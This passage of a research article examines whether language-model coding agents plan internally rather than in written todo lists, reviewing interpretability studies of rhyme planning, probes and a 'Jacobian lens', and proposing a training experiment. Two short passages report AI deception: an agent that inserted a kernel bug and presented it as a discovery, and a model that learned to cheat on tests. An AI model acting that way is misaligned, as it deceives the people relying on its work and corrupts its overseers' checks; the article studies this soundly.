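The guide, however, gives "Implement the plan in this Markdown file" as an example of a weak goal. A strong goal is for Codex to port a library, keep its public interface compatible and pass the original tests. This emphasizes checking the result over following steps, and leaves the agent free to change its approach. OpenAI's plan files from 2025 required the agent to record both the steps and the checks. Liu's advice keeps the checks but relies less on the steps, much as Anthropic's engineer dropped sprints but kept the specification and evaluator.

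Devin's users may also see fewer plans before work begins. Alberti says Devin can already watch a Slack channel and start on a problem without anyone asking, and he expects 90% of agent sessions to begin this way within a year or two. In such a session, the user may first hear about the problem when Devin sends the fix. Nobody would be there to edit a plan at the start, so a written plan would mainly help people understand the finished work.

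## Evidence of planning in the model's activations

When a model finishes a long task without a todo list, its commands don't show whether it represented the later steps in advance or worked out each one when it got there. Researchers with access to the model's activations can search them for the unwritten steps. They have mostly studied poems, short programs and games, and seldom coding agents.

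### What would count as a plan

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, set two conditions for internal planning. They describe activations in terms of features, which are directions in the network's activations that often correspond to a word or concept. Suppose the model is about to write the token y_n and will later write y_m. A feature that is active beforehand counts as planning for y_m if:

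1. y_m is among the tokens that the feature most strongly promotes, and
2. subtracting the feature from the activations changes y_n, changes at least one token between y_n and y_m, and removes y_m from the output.

They leave out cases where y_m already appears in the prompt, because the feature might only reflect the word that is there.

Many studies use a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict something from activations. A probe can test only the first condition, and activations can contain information about a later word without the model ever using that information. A feature can also encode the later word but have no effect until the model is about to write it, which Nainani and colleagues call improvisation.

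The same conditions can apply to a coding agent's steps instead of tokens. In the refactor that merges three date parsers, the agent would need to represent "accept blank dates" while still working on earlier steps. Altering that representation would have to change both the earlier work and the later step. For example, the agent might no longer write the parser to allow for a missing date.

Search requires more than planning. A network that searches represents at least two possible continuations and something about where each would lead, then chooses by comparing them. To test for search, a researcher could alter the network's predicted result for one continuation and see whether the choice changes. An agent that recalls a familiar routine, such as patching and then testing, could meet both conditions for planning without comparing alternatives. The difference matters for inner alignment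 because theories of mesa-optimization are about models that search.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025). In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have written this line word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or it could have chosen "rabbit" before starting the line.

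The researchers investigated in several steps:

1. They built a more interpretable copy of the model, with 30 million features in place of its neurons, and traced which features led to "rabbit".
2. Important ones were active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit".
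3. They suppressed the "rabbit" features in the original model. It then wrote a line leading to "habit", with different words on the way.
4. They injected features for a word of their own choice, either "rabbit" or "green", into 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.
5. They tried the same kind of change at other tokens in the couplet, and found that it worked only at the line break.

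In one of the 25 poems, the model originally followed a line about moonlight with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which changed the whole line, not just the last word. The tracing also showed that the "rabbit" features contributed to the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit.

This meets both conditions for planning. It is weaker evidence of search. Two candidate words were active at once, but the researchers didn't show that the model compared the lines they would lead to. They also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not have planned the others, or the method may have missed the plans.

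The plan in the couplet covers a line of seven words, all of which the model writes itself. The refactor takes about 25 tool calls, and each can return something the model didn't expect. An internal plan for the refactor would have to last through thousands of tokens of code and test output, and change when a test failed. The couplet shows that a language model can plan in its activations, but it doesn't require a plan to last that long.

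### How far ahead other models plan

Not all models handle the couplet the same way. Nainani and colleagues gave the first line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google, which completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They found no feature that met both conditions. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), probes could read the coming rhyme at the end of the first line in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. That result alone would suggest that all three families plan, but only Gemma-3-27B used the information to write the second line.

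*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) compared Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the simplest tasks, a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an" rather than "a". The models that planned had features for "accountant" that caused them to choose "an", and this ability increased with model size. When writing couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

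Nainani and colleagues also tested the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B on 60 problems that it could solve with short Python programs. They could classify its method on 24 of them, and found that it planned on 13 and improvised on 11. One problem was to sort a list of pairs by the second item, which has index 1 in Python. When the model was about to write a comma, a feature from a few tokens earlier was already promoting the "1" that came later in the line. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. This counts as planning by their definition, though it happened within a single line of code.

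Researchers who probe a model's activations for information about later text usually find that it fades quickly with distance. *Where's the Plan?* reports that in ordinary prose, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guesses based on word frequency. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) examined models while they wrote out their reasoning. Even in a model adapted to the tasks, a probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time only for the next two steps. The paper found no precise overall plan early in the reasoning.

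An agent's actions may be easier to predict than its words. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on a navigation task with four possible moves. After the model had written its reasoning, a probe predicted the next move with 66.49% accuracy. The best probe for predicting all of the next five moves used activations from before the reasoning and was right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time (0.25⁵), but routes often continue in one direction, so a probe could do much better than that by predicting that the agent will keep going straight.

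After reasoning, the activations contained more information about the next few moves and less about the rest of the route. This may be because the model can look back at the route it wrote in its reasoning text, so it has less need to represent the whole route at every token.

*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) comes closest to studying the work that a todo list would cover. It uses probes trained on the activations of agents as they edited code and ran tests. The probes performed well above chance at detecting whether the current program was fully correct, and could predict the outcome of a future edit up to about 25 steps in advance. The paper concludes that the agents have some idea of the programs they will later write.

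Predicting a run's outcome from activations doesn't necessarily show that the model has a plan. If the activations reflect how hard a bug looks, a probe can predict that the eventual fix will pass even if the model hasn't represented any fix. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a test that stops each run after one, three, five or ten turns and measures how well a probe ranks successful runs above failed runs of the same task. Since the task is the same, its difficulty can't explain a good ranking. But a probe that passed this test might still be detecting an early mistake instead of a step the model plans to take later.

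The longest internal plans come from networks trained to play games. Nainani and colleagues describe a study of the chess program Leela Chess Zero in which other researchers detected the best moves up to three half-moves ahead. The game-playing agent mentioned earlier, which planned worse when researchers altered its activations, played Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. According to Nainani and colleagues, its activations encoded the sequence of box moves needed to solve the puzzle. It was trained by reinforcement learning and had no built-in planner, so rewarding success can produce internal planning. Unlike a coding agent, though, it couldn't write a plan down, so the result doesn't show whether a coding agent would learn to plan internally or in writing.

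### Unspoken steps on the way to an answer

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reported a method for reading words that a model is in a position to say but hasn't said. They call it the Jacobian lens. If h_{ℓ,t} is the vector of activations at layer ℓ and token t, the lens uses the average

J_ℓ = E[∂h_{final,t′} / ∂h_{ℓ,t}], for t′ ≥ t

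J_ℓ measures how a small change at layer ℓ affects the final layer, at the same token and later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. Because J_ℓ is an average over many prompts, the list shows which words the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, rather than its effect in one text.

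The researchers asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 questions that each had one unspoken intermediate step. After the swap, the answer matched the new step in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

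The researchers also exchanged the answers themselves, to check whether the direction for "spider" already contained some of the answer "8". Exchanging the intermediate step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than exchanging the answer, so the model had used "spider" before it worked out the number. With the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed Opus 4.5 reaching 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers.

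These experiments show that the models compute intermediate results that affect the answer without writing them down. An intermediate result such as "spider" is part of working out the next word, though, not a plan for later text. The paper's evidence of planning comes from another couplet. The lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" in the activations changed the last two words from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the swap affected the word before the rhyme as well.

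In one example, Opus 4.6, working as a coding agent, had failed to find a bug in an operating system's kernel and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. This suggests that an agent's activations can reveal an intention slightly before its text does. The evidence is a single transcript, and the researchers read the activations without altering them.

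The lens would have difficulty showing a whole coding plan. It shows only concepts that have a single token, and lists them without showing how they relate. A readout of "parser", "blank" and "tests" wouldn't show which step came first. The number of concepts visible at once also seems limited. When a model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were visible in the lens at any one time, though the model can still look back at the others in the text.

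Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest directions that the lens identified at each token. This reduced the model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems much more when it had to answer directly than when it could write out its working. They infer that written steps take over some of what the model would otherwise hold internally. The result makes it plausible that training could move planning into or out of the written text, depending on how much the reward discourages writing.

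### Comparisons before and after training

To show that training moves planning into the activations, researchers have to measure the same model before and after training. Nainani and colleagues expected training after the initial phase, including reinforcement learning, to strengthen planning, but they tested only instruction tuning. The untuned version of Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 problems on which the tuned version had improvised, and seven of the 13 on which the tuned version had planned.

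This is weak evidence that tuning improved planning, because the researchers had chosen problems that the tuned model could solve and the 13 may have been harder. But they found planning in the untuned model too. On one problem it was planning towards two formulas, and when the researchers suppressed the wrong one, the model wrote the correct formula. They conclude that tuning helped the model choose between plans it could already make.

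Gurnee and colleagues compared a finished Claude model with its base model, the version before any training as an assistant. In one prompt, a user said they had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that the pain was gone. In the finished model, the lens showed "unsafe" and "WARNING" while the model was still reading the message. The base model's readout was about pain, although both models gave similar replies. On nine prompts that mentioned a bereavement, words of sympathy also appeared earlier in the finished model. Training had made part of the coming reply appear earlier in the activations, which is a step towards planning. But these were short chats, and the comparison can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the rest of the assistant training.

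The researchers also examined one model at four stages, including before and after reinforcement learning on coding tasks. This model had learned to cheat on tests, and they counted words such as "fake" and "secretly" in the lens at the start of its responses. These words were already common after the model was trained on documents about cheating, and became more common after the reinforcement learning that followed. The stages and tasks are suited to studying how training affects a coding agent's planning, but the word counts measure a tendency to deceive rather than which steps the model would take next.

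*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) has a design closer to what is needed. It trained Qwen2.5-3B as an agent in a small artificial environment, rewarding only the final result, and in three of the six runs it saved a copy of the model every 15 rounds of training. It used probes to test whether the model's activations recorded the environment's hidden state, such as a running count. Within its training budget, the model learned the immediate task but not the count. The experiment is preliminary, and it tested whether training teaches an agent to track its current state, which an agent could do without planning ahead.

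Some training methods are described as making planning internal in a different sense. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) trains an agent to predict and evaluate the results of its plans itself, instead of relying on a separate model. The planning is internal to the agent's policy, but it could still take place in reasoning text.

A brief search in October 2026 found no study that measures a language model's internal planning both before and after reinforcement learning on long agentic tasks. That comparison is needed to tell whether such training moves planning into the activations.

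### Tracking work by rereading it

Without such a comparison, a model that used to need a todo list and now manages without one can't be assumed to keep the list internally, because a coding agent can reread its transcript at every turn. Suppose it has switched nine of 14 callers to the new date parser. Its nine edits are in the context, and a search of the repository will list the other five. It can pick one, edit it and search again. When the search finds none, the user's request or a habit from training leads it to run the tests. The work looks planned from start to finish, even though the network never has to represent more than the next step.

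In the earlier notation, the agent chooses action a_t from π(a_t | h_t), where h_t is the text it has at turn t. This doesn't require its activations at turn t to contain a_{t+5}. By turn t + 5 the agent has five more results to read, which may be enough for it to work out what to do.

A model could therefore improve at unaided tracking by getting better at finding information in a long context. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports results that fit this. In a task where models generated random samples, their activations were much less predictive of tokens further ahead. With more context, though, predictions from the activations became far more accurate, explaining nearly 80% of the variation in future tokens for a Llama model and close to all of it for a Qwen model. The paper interprets this as the models sticking more closely to a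 plan they have inferred. The models could also have been finding a pattern in the earlier text and continuing it.

Activations can also record progress without containing a plan. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. These words resemble the statuses on a todo list, but the model could have worked them out from the numbers it had already written.

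Deleting part of the transcript can't show whether the model was rereading that text or planning internally, because the deletion also removes the activations computed from it. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to change the activations and leave the text in place.

### An experiment to compare the explanations

A research group could train an open model and run the missing comparison on it. The tasks should include a later choice that neither the request nor the repository settles, such as whether to handle blank dates in the shared parser or in the export script. If only one choice makes sense, a probe can predict it from the task without detecting a plan.

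1. Save copies of the model before reinforcement learning, at intervals during it and at the end.
2. Run each copy many times on the same tasks under four conditions: with all writing allowed, without external plans, without reasoning text, and without either. Check code comments and commit messages too, since a model may put its plans there.
3. Stop the runs at several points and train probes to predict the later choice. Train them on some tasks and test them on others.
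4. Give a separate model only the text from each run and have it make the same prediction.
5. Exchange the representation of one choice for the other, leave the text unchanged, and let the agent continue. As a control, make a change of the same size in a random direction.

The fourth step is needed because a rise in the probe's accuracy can be misleading. Training may make an agent more consistent, and so easier to predict from its transcript alone. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 60% to 80% over training, while the text-only model's rises from 55% to 75%. The probe's accuracy has improved by 20 points, but its lead over the text-only model is still five points.

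Even a larger advantage would not show that the agent uses the information. For that, let E be the share of runs in which exchanging the representations changes both the later choice and at least one step leading to it. Let C be the same share for the random change. The effect of training is

(E_after − C_after) − (E_before − C_before)

If E rises from 10% to 35% while C stays at 5%, the effect is 25 percentage points. The effect and the agent's success rate under each condition would together help distinguish four explanations.

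| Explanation | Success when the agent can't write | Effect of exchanging representations before the agent has written the step |
|---|---|---|
| Training strengthened external plans | Falls more than before training, mainly without external plans | Little change over training |
| Training moved planning into reasoning text | Falls more than before training, mainly without reasoning text | Little change over training |
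| Training moved planning into activations | Holds up better than before training | Grows over training |
| The agent got better at rereading its work | Holds up better than before training | Little change over training |

The last two explanations predict the same success rates, so only the intervention can distinguish them. Testing for search would also require changing the outcome the agent predicts for each choice.

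Removing reasoning text from a model that has always used it may lower its success rate just because the situation is unfamiliar. Training a separate copy under each of the four conditions would take more compute, but it would avoid this problem. It would also show whether reinforcement learning produces internal planning when a model has nowhere to write.

The researchers would need to test their tools on plans the agent has written down, because failing to find an unwritten plan means little if the same method misses a written one. The result could depend on how long after the plan they read the activations. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) reports that in the household game ALFWorld, a measure it calls the plan-exchange contrast fell to about a quarter of its size between the agent's first and second actions after a plan. If the trace of a written plan fades that quickly, a probe that reads the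 activations ten actions later could miss it, even though the agent can still reread the plan.
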